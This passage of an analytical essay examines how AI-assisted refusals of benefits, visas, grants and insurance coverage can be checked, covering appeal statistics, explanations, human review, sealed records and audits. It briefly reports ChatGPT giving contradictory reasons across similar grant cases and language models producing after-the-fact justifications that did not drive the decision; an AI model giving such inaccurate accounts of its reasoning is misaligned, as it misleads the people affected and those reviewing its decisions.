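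Checking refusals has not sped up as much as writing them. Suppose an official used to take two hours to write a refusal and a reviewer took one hour to check it against the file. One reviewer could keep up with two officials. If the official now takes six minutes, she can write 20 refusals in two hours, and it would take 10 reviewers to keep up with her. An office may not have enough claims to reach that rate. But if it cuts staff and puts none of the time saved into review, it will issue just as many refusals with fewer people who have read the files.

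Reviewers could also use language models. A model can quickly check whether a cited rule exists or whether a date in a letter matches the file, and offices should use it for that. But it can't establish from the letter and the file alone whether the stated reason caused the refusal, and it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the letter.

Comparing cases is more promising, because a writer who gives a good reason for each case may still contradict herself across cases. McMahon found such a pair among the grants. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, on the ground that recognising their contributions was in line with DEI. It answered "No" for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read about war, because "This initiative focuses on veterans." Either explanation might pass on its own, but together they strongly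 suggest that ethnicity made the difference. The two descriptions did differ in other ways as well. The organisers of the Chinese American project could not have made this comparison when their notice arrived, because the government had not yet disclosed the spreadsheet containing ChatGPT's answers.

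## What happens when people appeal

The grant recipients saw the government's spreadsheet because their lawyers went to court. Most people who lose a benefit, a visa or medical cover never go to court. To get a mistake corrected, a person has to learn how it was made, including whether software was involved, find something wrong with the decision, and appeal in time. Somebody then has to review the case properly. Even if the appeal succeeds, the institution may keep making the same mistake with other people.

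People drop out at each of these stages, but official figures usually start with those who file.

### What a visa applicant can find out

Canada's immigration department uses a program to sort visitor visa applications and has published an unusual amount about it. Canadian rules require an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a standard questionnaire on the risks of such systems, and the National Research Council also reviewed the program's design. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares these documents with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration.

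According to the documents, the program is a decision tree that sorts applications by complexity and can approve an applicant's eligibility in some cases. It can't refuse anyone, and the officers who refuse applicants don't see its analysis. The council called the approach "excellent, simple and clear". It suggested trying more complex models too, but the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

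An applicant cannot learn from any of this how much money she needs in the bank. Only nine of the questionnaire's 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer, and the department's answers give little detail about which facts the program uses. Many of the supporting records are not public.

Applicants compare notes online. One Reddit user described a friend who applied for a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. The friend reported having C$1,500 for the stop, but an officer refused him, partly for insufficient finances. "Is this not enough?" the user asked. In similar threads, people recommended proof of property or a letter from an employer. This kind of recourse may improve the next application, but it doesn't help anyone show that the last refusal was wrong.

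Only about 5 per cent of the posts were in groups that the researchers linked specifically to visitor visas, and Reddit users are not a representative sample of applicants. The posts also can't show whether the program treated anyone badly. The study is better evidence about the documents, which help an auditor far more than an applicant. Publishing the whole decision tree would do little to change that, because the man with the layover needs to know how much money the officer thought a four-hour stop required.

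Applicants may not know whether the program affected them. In *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, Jagannathan quotes Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, who said that applicants have no formal way to challenge the program's classification. She also said that the records they can obtain contain no simple note of whether the program played a part. The department replied that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask it to reconsider.

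That reply may not be enough, because the sorting might affect refusals. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applications deserve refusal, and the program correctly approves the eligibility of 500 others. Officers then assess the remaining 500, of which 40 per cent deserve refusal, twice the overall rate. An officer who gets used to refusing that many may become more suspicious of a sound application, even if she never sees the program's analysis. Jagannathan reports that no independent review has examined whether the system produces uneven outcomes.

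Delay also makes people give up. The department's assessment rated the program's effect on people's rights as little or none, and its overall impact as moderate, a level meant for reversible effects. But one applicant on Reddit had watched the official processing time rise from about 210 days to more than 390. Another was pregnant and wanted her parents with her for the birth in November, which they would miss if the department refused them and reversed the refusal in January.

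### One denial in nine

The best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that cover many older Americans under the public Medicare programme. These plans often require prior authorization, which means the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. Insurers have to report these decisions to the government.

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of those denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the denials they reconsidered. About 470,000 appeals led to about 380,000 reversals, and nobody appealed the other 3.6 million denials.

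KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives more recent figures, covering the largest insurers in 2025. The figures also include Medicaid plans, for people on low incomes, and plans sold on the federal marketplace under the Affordable Care Act (ACA).

| Programme | Share of requests denied | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
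| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, largest insurers, 2025 | 12% | not reported | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, largest insurers, 2025 | 14% | not reported | 47% |
| ACA marketplace, largest insurers, 2025 | 18% | not reported | 43% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% |

The apparent fall in the share of Medicare Advantage appeals granted, from 80.7 to 67 per cent, may not be real. The 2025 figures leave out urgent requests and smaller insurers, and KFF weighted them by the number of members each plan had. Suppose two insurers have equal membership. One gets 100 appeals and grants 40, and the other gets 900 and grants 810. Together they grant 85 per cent of appeals, but the average of their rates, weighted by membership, is only 65 per cent. Most insurers didn't publish the number of appeals in 2025, so outsiders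 can't redo the calculation.

A high reversal rate can also mean that an appeal system works well. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. This doesn't happen automatically with the other private plans. KFF reports that the health department's inspector general suggested automatic review encourages Medicare Advantage insurers to review their own denials more carefully.

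### From 8 to 98 per cent

People often treat the reversal rate as an error rate. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100 of them, and reviewers reverse 80. Even if the reviewers are always right, those figures establish only that 80 denials were wrong and 20 were right. The other 900 could all have been right or all have been wrong:

lowest possible share wrong = 80 ÷ 1,000 = 8 per cent

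highest possible share wrong = (80 + 900) ÷ 1,000 = 98 per cent

The 2024 Medicare Advantage figures give almost the same range, about 9 to 98 per cent, and the range is even wider if reviewers also make mistakes.

Patients with the strongest cases may be the most likely to appeal, in which case most of the unchallenged denials could be sound. But a very ill patient may have an excellent case and no energy to pursue it. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5 to 11.5 per cent, yet more than eight in ten appeals still succeeded every year. If people had previously appealed only the best cases, the extra appeals should have succeeded less often. This is weak evidence against the view that people mostly appeal the strongest cases, since the kinds of denial may also have changed, and little can be inferred from it about the nearly nine in ten denials that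 people still don't appeal.

"Wrong" is also ambiguous. KFF points out that some requests may have lacked the required documents. In those cases the insurer made a reasonable decision on the file, but the patient still didn't get the treatment she needed. The public figures do not separate these cases from ones where the insurer misread a complete file.

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the health department's inspector general, looked at requests to enter skilled nursing facilities, which provide nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay. According to PALTmed's summary (2026), 19 insurers denied 12 per cent of these requests in June 2024. People appealed 18 per cent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of the denials that were appealed. The inspector general concluded that "some enrollees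 were initially denied medically necessary care", as quoted in AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*. The word "some" is appropriate because, on these figures, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere between 17 and 99 per cent.

Reversals were much less common for other kinds of care. ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs* gives reversal rates of 43 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation and 36 per cent for long-term acute care hospitals. The rate for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14 to 86 per cent across insurers, so a patient's chance of winning may depend heavily on her insurer.

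The least reliable use of a reversal rate is in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs blame a program called nH Predict, which estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. UnitedHealth has said the program is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

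The complaint alleges that about 90 per cent of these denials failed on appeal, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* traces the widely repeated claim that the program has a "90% error rate" to this allegation. On those figures, the true share of wrong denials could be anything from 0.18 to 99.98 per cent, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. The low appeal rate is much more troubling than the 90 per cent figure, because it means that hardly any of the denials were checked.

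An outside reviewer could narrow the range with little work by examining 400 randomly chosen unchallenged denials. This would estimate the share that were wrong to within about 5 percentage points. If that share were 30 per cent, the total number of wrong denials in the example with 1,000 denials would be 80 + 270 = 350, or 35 per cent.

### Whether explanations discourage appeals

A good explanation should help people find grounds for appeal, but it may also persuade them not to look for any. The UCD Smurfit School press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes an experiment in which researchers in Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court using AI had ruled against them. One group received no explanation, another read about how the AI worked, and a third read about how it had reached its recommendation in their case.

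On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read about their own result. The researchers attribute most of the effect on trust to people feeling respected.

These changes are moderate. A score of 4 is the middle of the scale, so the explanations moved people from distrust to roughly neutral, and people still leaned slightly towards appealing. Intentions are also a poor guide to behaviour, since an imaginary appeal takes no effort.

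The fall could reflect informed acceptance, in which people give up appeals they would have lost. It could also be pacification, in which people give up appeals whether or not the decision was right. The average can't distinguish between them. In this invented example, half the decisions are mistaken:

| Explanation | Appeals against sound decisions | Appeals against mistaken decisions | All appeals |
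| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| States the facts used | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| Friendly, with no facts | 35% | 35% | 35% |

Both explanations reduce appeals from 50 to 35 per cent. The factual one does this by helping people tell sound decisions from mistaken ones, while the friendly one discourages everyone equally.

In the Dublin results, the general account of how the AI worked reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as the account of the person's own result, which suggests that the explanations pacified people. A true general account can give someone a reason to trust the system as a whole, but it can't reveal a mistake in her case. The importance of respect also suggests pacification. Courts should treat people respectfully, but they can send a respectful letter with a wrong ruling.

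To find out, researchers would need decisions with a known right answer and something at stake. They could pay volunteers to sort invoices, let a program decide who earns a bonus, and plant an error in half the refusals. Some volunteers would get no explanation, some the figures the program used, and others a pleasant letter without figures. An appeal would take ten minutes of unpaid time. If the pleasant letter reduced appeals against the planted errors, it would be pacifying people. A fourth group could get a convincing but false reason, like the invented letter about the benefit claimant's job and rent.

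Until someone runs such a test, an institution shouldn't count a fall in appeals as evidence that its explanations are good.

### The person who reviews the case

A person who appeals depends on a reviewer who can disagree with the software. Psychologists call the tendency to follow a machine too readily automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight with the help of a computer that was usually right. They missed about four in ten of the problems the computer failed to warn them about, although the gauges showed those problems. Students without the computer missed hardly any.

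Officials may defer to algorithms less than this suggests. In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three Dutch experiments, one with civil servants, in which people followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. This is only partly reassuring, because a reviewer can also defer too much to a human colleague.

In *Man and machine*, a review of research on judges who use risk scores, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) stress the need to understand how judges interact with these tools. Rules often take that interaction for granted. In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people mostly can't do what such policies expect of them. Requiring human review can then make a bad system look safe and let the agency blame the reviewer when the system fails. Green wanted agencies to show, before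 using an algorithm, that it suited the task and that the planned oversight worked in tests.

His criticism applies most strongly to review of every case. Suppose a program recommends 1,000 refusals, of which 50 are mistaken, and a reviewer catches 60 per cent of mistaken refusals but wrongly reverses 10 per cent of sound ones. If she reviews all 1,000, she corrects 30 mistakes and makes 95 new ones. If she reviews only 100 appeals, 40 of them against mistaken refusals, she corrects 24 mistakes and makes 6 new ones. Reviewing every case therefore does more harm than good unless a wrong refusal is over three times as bad as a wrong grant, while reviewing only the appeals is clearly useful.

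Rubber-stamping can therefore be defensible at the first stage if tests have shown the program is accurate, mistakes are easy to reverse and the office doesn't pretend someone has examined each case. It isn't defensible on appeal, where the person has asked for an independent look and the cases are more likely to contain mistakes.

Some reviewers have no real chance to disagree. The advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, citing internal documents, reports that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the days the program projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. An employee in that position might follow the program even if she had no automation bias. A separate complaint against the insurer Cigna alleges that a system let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second.

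In Canada, the lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed told Jagannathan that internal figures suggest officers spend under two minutes on each visitor application. That could be enough time to approve a simple application, but not to weigh a disputed one. Ziaie Moayyed believes that officers look for reasons to refuse a file once a sorting program has flagged it as high-risk. But the department says officers do not see the program's analysis, and she has found risk labels in officers' notes only a handful of times among thousands of cases. Officers may leave the labels out of their notes, or most may never see them.

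The nursing facility figures show that a second review can work. Insurers reversed 95 per cent of their own denials that were appealed, so their reviewers were able to disagree with the first decision. These reviewers also knew that an independent reviewer would see any denial they upheld, and the high reversal rate under that condition fits the psychological research on accountability.

The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the British justice system affected the people whose cases went through them. In the evaluations it reviewed, staff were mostly asked whether the tools saved time.

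### Correcting the system

A successful appeal corrects one decision, and insurers have little financial reason to correct any others. Even if every denial were wrong and every appeal succeeded, an insurer that received appeals against 11.5 per cent of its denials would still avoid paying for most of the treatment it had refused.

Reversals could show an institution where its system goes wrong. If a reviewer finds that a program misread one patient's mobility test, the insurer could search for other denials based on the same error and reopen them, including those nobody appealed. Australia's benefits department could have done this when tribunal members ruled against income averaging.

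The American Hospital Association reports, from the inspector general's findings, that naviHealth handled half of nursing facility requests. It denied 14 per cent of them, while insurers that made their own decisions denied 11 per cent and other contractors 9 per cent. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of naviHealth's denials on appeal. These differences justify an investigation by regulators, but software may not have caused them, since naviHealth may have had different patients.

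The inspector general recommended that the government regularly collect figures by type of care and by contractor. The government has begun a pilot and plans to require more detailed reporting from Medicare Advantage insurers from 2027. A bill in Congress would also require these insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied with technology such as AI. Current totals do not separate those decisions from the rest.

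Lawsuits can address some problems that individual appeals miss. In February 2025 a federal judge allowed the Lokken case to continue on the claim that UnitedHealth had broken promises in its contracts about how it would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 another judge ordered the company to disclose how it built nH Predict and whether it meant the program to replace doctors, which an ordinary appeal would never have revealed. But winning the contract claim would establish that the company made its decisions in the wrong way, and many patients might still have to show that they needed more care.

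The families want to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, which could include people who gave up after the first letter. The Cigna plaintiffs are also seeking a joint case. On 30 October they asked a California court to approve a class of 3 million people, arguing that this was the only realistic way to handle the claims (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

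## Records that let stated reasons be checked

A court can order an institution to hand over the records behind its decisions, as one did with UnitedHealth, but only if somebody kept them. If an office stores only the refusal letter and the outcome, a later reader can't tell whether the stated reason led to the refusal or a language model added it afterwards.

### The record behind one refusal

In the benefit case, the software records an income of 2,150 against a limit of 2,000 and refuses the claim. A language model then drafts the letter and an official sends it. With invented details, a useful record might look like this:

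| Time | What the office stores |
| --- | --- |
| 10:04:10 | Data as held: payments of 1,650, 250 and 250, the last two with the same bank reference. Total 2,150 |
| 10:04:10 | Rule and version: refuse if monthly income is above 2,000 (program version 7) |
| 10:04:11 | Output: refuse, income above limit |
| 10:06:02 | Name and version of the language model, and the full prompt, with the claimant's file attached |
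| 10:06:09 | Raw draft: gives the income figure, then adds that her job is steady and her rent is low |
| 11:31 | Human edit: official deletes the sentence about job and rent |
| 11:32 | Name of the official, her authority to decide such claims, and her approval of the refusal and the letter |

Anyone who reads this can see that income came first and that the model added the job and the rent two minutes after the refusal. If the official had deleted the income figure and kept the rent, the earlier entries would show that too. The office also has to keep the data it held on the day of the decision. If it corrects the income next month and overwrites the old figure, nobody can reconstruct why it refused her.

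The record should include the program's output even when a person signs the decision, because the output may have determined it. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Machine*, give the example of a loan officer who may approve only applicants with scores above 580. If the software gives someone a score of 580, the officer has to refuse the loan.

### Sealing the record

These entries are worth little if the office can rewrite them once an appeal arrives. In 2017 Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The office's software combines the record with a secret key and computes a short string of characters:

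commitment = f(record, key)

The office publishes the string and keeps the record and the key secret. Nobody can work out the record from the string. If the claimant appeals, the office reveals the record and the key, and her lawyer repeats the calculation. If the office had changed even one digit of the record, the lawyer would get a different string.

An office could try to cheat by sealing two records, one about income and one about need, and later opening whichever suited it. Publishing exactly one numbered commitment for each decision would prevent that. The office could also seal nonsense or refuse to open the record. Kroll and his co-authors suggested that an overseer might then assume the worst about the contents.

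They also wanted outsiders to be able to check a secret rule. A lender could seal its scoring rule, an applicant's data and the result, then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the rule gives that result for those data without revealing any of them. This would reassure an applicant who feared that the lender had made up a special rule for her. It wouldn't help the benefit claimant, because the sealed data would include the duplicate payment and the proof would still be valid with the figure of 2,150.

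Kroll and his co-authors illustrated their method with the American lottery for 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Without the method, an official could rerun the draw until a favoured applicant won. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) combines similar tools to design records that nobody can back-date and that the public can audit without seeing the contents. These proposals show how sealing could work, but not whether a busy benefit office would do it properly.

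In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to Kroll and colleagues' *Accountable Algorithms*, Kim (2017) argued that technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in society and not in the code. A lender could prove it applied the same rule to everyone even if the rule was discriminatory.

### Running the decision again

A sealed output is hard to examine if the program that produced it no longer exists. Landau and colleagues therefore recommend that a government system be required to reproduce the same output from the same inputs when someone challenges a decision. Agencies would have to keep old versions of the system, including the parameters (the numbers a model has learned from data), and document the training data and design assumptions.

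Their 17 recommendations followed a two-day workshop in January 2024 with officials, technology companies and advocates. Beyond record-keeping, they recommend that agencies tell people when an automated process contributed to a decision about them, test the arrangements for challenging such decisions on real cases before launch, and be ready to abandon a system if people can't effectively contest its decisions. They also say that a program's criteria should never replace the legal ones. If the law promises medically necessary treatment, for example, a patient must be able to raise facts that the program did not consider.

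This is expert advice, not a trial result. The reproducibility requirement is easy to meet for a program that applies an income limit but hard for a language model, which is a good reason to let the simpler program decide.

### Complete records that are false

Brandes holds that a reader with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, know its limits, work it out again and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from those uses. Six concern the decision itself: what someone claimed, why the matter was still open, what material the decision-maker used, who decided, under which rule, and with what result. The other four, which are easier to forget, cover what the decision does not establish, what must stay true for it to hold, whether anyone can repeat it, and where to challenge it. The benefit record would need a line stating that the refusal is not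 a finding of dishonesty, and another giving the route of appeal.

Brandes considers an ordinary log sufficient when an agreed rule settles a matter mechanically. The decision to refuse the claimant was mechanical and still wrong, but a log of the payments would have been enough to expose the mistake. A decision about whether she was in need would require the fuller record. If a model contributed to that decision, Brandes would file the model's output with the evidence and record separately who adopted the output and under which rule.

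Brandes tested automatic checks on 164 altered versions of three invented records, each version with one defect. A basic format check rejected the 51 with a missing section and none of the others. It also accepted a record in which all 19 fields meant to answer the ten questions were blank. Three further checks caught the remaining defects, but Brandes had designed both the defects and the checks, so the results are weak evidence about real offices.

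Brandes took the record of a disputed decision, changed the dissenting vote to agreement and described the result as unanimous. The false record passed all the checks. A reader could have discovered the changes only by comparing the record with another source, such as the voting software's log.

One check requires the office to create the record within 24 hours of the decision. This limit is sensible for an official writing from memory, but a language model can produce an after-the-fact justification in seconds. An automated system therefore has to log each step as it happens.

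Brandes also examined 25 real statements of reasons from an EU database where online platforms report restricting somebody's content. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, and a stricter reading raised that to 24. One platform had entered the French word for "empty" in the compulsory field for the facts. The sample can't establish how common these failures are, because the database holds more than 4.7 billion statements and a language model did the grading, though Brandes checked it. But the sample shows that an organisation can easily fill in a compulsory field without giving a reason. Brandes did not test whether people with fuller records find more mistakes, which a benefit office would most want to know before paying for such records.

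### Four checks on the refusal

A reviewer can use the benefit office's record to test the stated reasons. In this version, the official left the model's sentence in, so the letter cites the claimant's income as well as her job and rent.

| Check | "Your income was 2,150" | "Your job is steady and your rent is low" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the office log the reason before the outcome? | Yes, at 10:04:10 | No, it first appears at 10:06:09 |
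| Does correcting or changing the stated fact change the result? | Yes, an income of 1,900 leads to a grant | No, the program refuses her whatever her job and rent |
| Does the same reason decide like cases? | Yes, all 84 claims recorded above 2,000 that month ended in refusal | No, 310 people with steady jobs and low rents got the benefit |
| Can a reviewer reproduce the output? | Yes, version 7 gives 2,150 and a refusal | The refusal, yes, but the program never reads her job or rent |

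The claimant was entitled to the money even though the income figure passes every check. The checks establish only that the office acted on an income of 2,150, so a reviewer also needs her bank statement, which shows that she earned 1,900.

If a program uses only the inputs listed in its record, a reason that appears after the output can't have affected it. The order of entries is weaker evidence about an official, who may have had the reason in mind and written it down later. Even a reason logged before the decision may have had no effect on it, as experiments on language models' written reasoning have found.

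Changing one fact at a time can hide a real ground for refusal if there are two. If the scheme also had a savings limit of 10,000 and the claimant had 12,000, she would still be refused if the reviewer only corrected her income or only reduced her savings. The reviewer would have to change both to discover that either was enough to refuse her.

Comparing similar cases showed that ChatGPT had given contradictory reasons in the humanities grants case. Caputo recommends testing claims about what drove a decision against the system's behaviour in similar cases, and checking all the evidence cited in the explanation against the file. But comparing cases can't test a vague reason such as "your circumstances", and it won't reveal a mistake the system makes consistently.

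Reproducing the output would be harder if a language model had made the decision. Software can repeat its random choices if the office saves the seed, the number used to generate them. Kroll and colleagues recommended saving the seed for randomised decisions. But an office that rents a model may not control the seed, and the supplier may have retired the version it used. The reviewer could still run the stored prompt 100 times on the closest version available. If 58 runs ended in refusal, she couldn't confirm what happened on the day, but she would know that the case was close and that a person should decide it.

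### Caputo's three proposals

A reviewer who applies these checks learns about one refusal, or at most a group of similar ones. American agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo wants legal scrutiny of the systems as well as the decisions.

An agency would have to keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system it relies on in making rules or deciding cases. The dossier would describe what the system does, where its data came from, how well it performs for different groups, how the agency tests and monitors it, and which official is responsible. It would also list every change to the system and the known weaknesses of any explanations it produces. The agency would have to report whether human reviewers ever use their power to disagree. The dossier would become part of the administrative record, so people could challenge a decision in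 court by pointing to a gap in the testing.

Caputo's second proposal would require an agency that materially changes a model to update the dossier, announce the change and explain its likely effects. A change could be material because it alters how many people the system refuses, which groups it affects, how it is built or which facts it relies on. If a disability model switches from relying mainly on work history to relying on medical evidence, applicants need to send different documents, even if the overall refusal rate stays the same. If a change in effect amended a legal rule, the normal process for amending rules would apply. The invented asset limit in Colorado's benefits software suggests that this procedure is worth having for ordinary programs too.

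Under Caputo's third proposal, "deference to audit", courts would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had kept the dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent verification. Caputo argues that demanding a conventional explanation for each AI-assisted decision would invite after-the-fact rationalisation and prove only that the agency can write a convincing one, whereas auditors can test what the system does.

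That is a strong argument for audits, but an audited system can still wrong an individual. If the benefit software counts a payment twice in one claim in 500, an auditor who examines 400 randomly chosen claims has a substantial chance of seeing no example:

0.998⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

Even an audit that finds the fault and puts the error rate at 0.2 per cent can't identify the person whose payment the software counted twice. She is disputing the software's figure for her earnings, which she says were 1,900, rather than the agency's testing.

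Caputo accepts that claimants could still win despite the presumption by identifying specific flaws in a system. He also wants individual explanations that give the actual reasons for a decision. The safest way to combine these ideas would be for courts to defer only on whether the agency may use the system at all. Once this claimant has produced a bank statement, a court should give the audit no weight in deciding whether her income was 2,150.

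### Staged logs, secrets and cost

An office that knows reviewers will check the order of entries can fake that order. It can decide to refuse, have a language model write reasons for a refusal, and only then ask for a verdict, all with genuine time stamps. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues in which some described people falsifying records. In one account, somebody changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. Commitments would expose those changes, because the altered records would no longer match the published strings, but they can't expose a record that was already false when the office sealed it.

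A second log that the office doesn't control would help more. If the model's supplier recorded six requests about a claim and the office had kept only one, the reviewer would know to ask about the other five.

Suppliers may object that such details are trade secrets, though the claimant's own payments and the total are not. Landau and colleagues want government contracts to stop suppliers from using that claim to obstruct a challenge. Caputo would let courts and the challengers' experts see the material in confidence, and thinks that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not decide people's rights. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) distinguishes systems that are hard to understand because they are complex from those that companies deliberately keep secret. An office can refuse to sign a contract that keeps a supplier's model secret, even if it cannot simplify the model.

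Privacy is a more serious objection, because the benefit record contains the claimant's bank payments, and attaching her whole file to the prompt puts everything else the office knows about her into the log. Comparing similar cases also means opening other people's files. The claimant should therefore get her own record, and an auditor bound by confidentiality should make the comparisons. Brandes does not settle how long an organisation should keep such records or who may see them. A reasonable minimum is to keep them for as long as the office can reopen the decision, so that an office that can demand money back after five years still has its evidence.

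A benefit office could store these records cheaply, but reviewing them would take a lot of staff time. A million records of 20 kilobytes each would take up 20 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of a random 1 per cent would need about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Caputo expects the cost of auditing AI to grow more slowly than the complexity of the systems, partly because auditors can reuse their tests across many decisions. He concedes that otherwise the dossier will become another layer of paperwork and the proposal will have failed.
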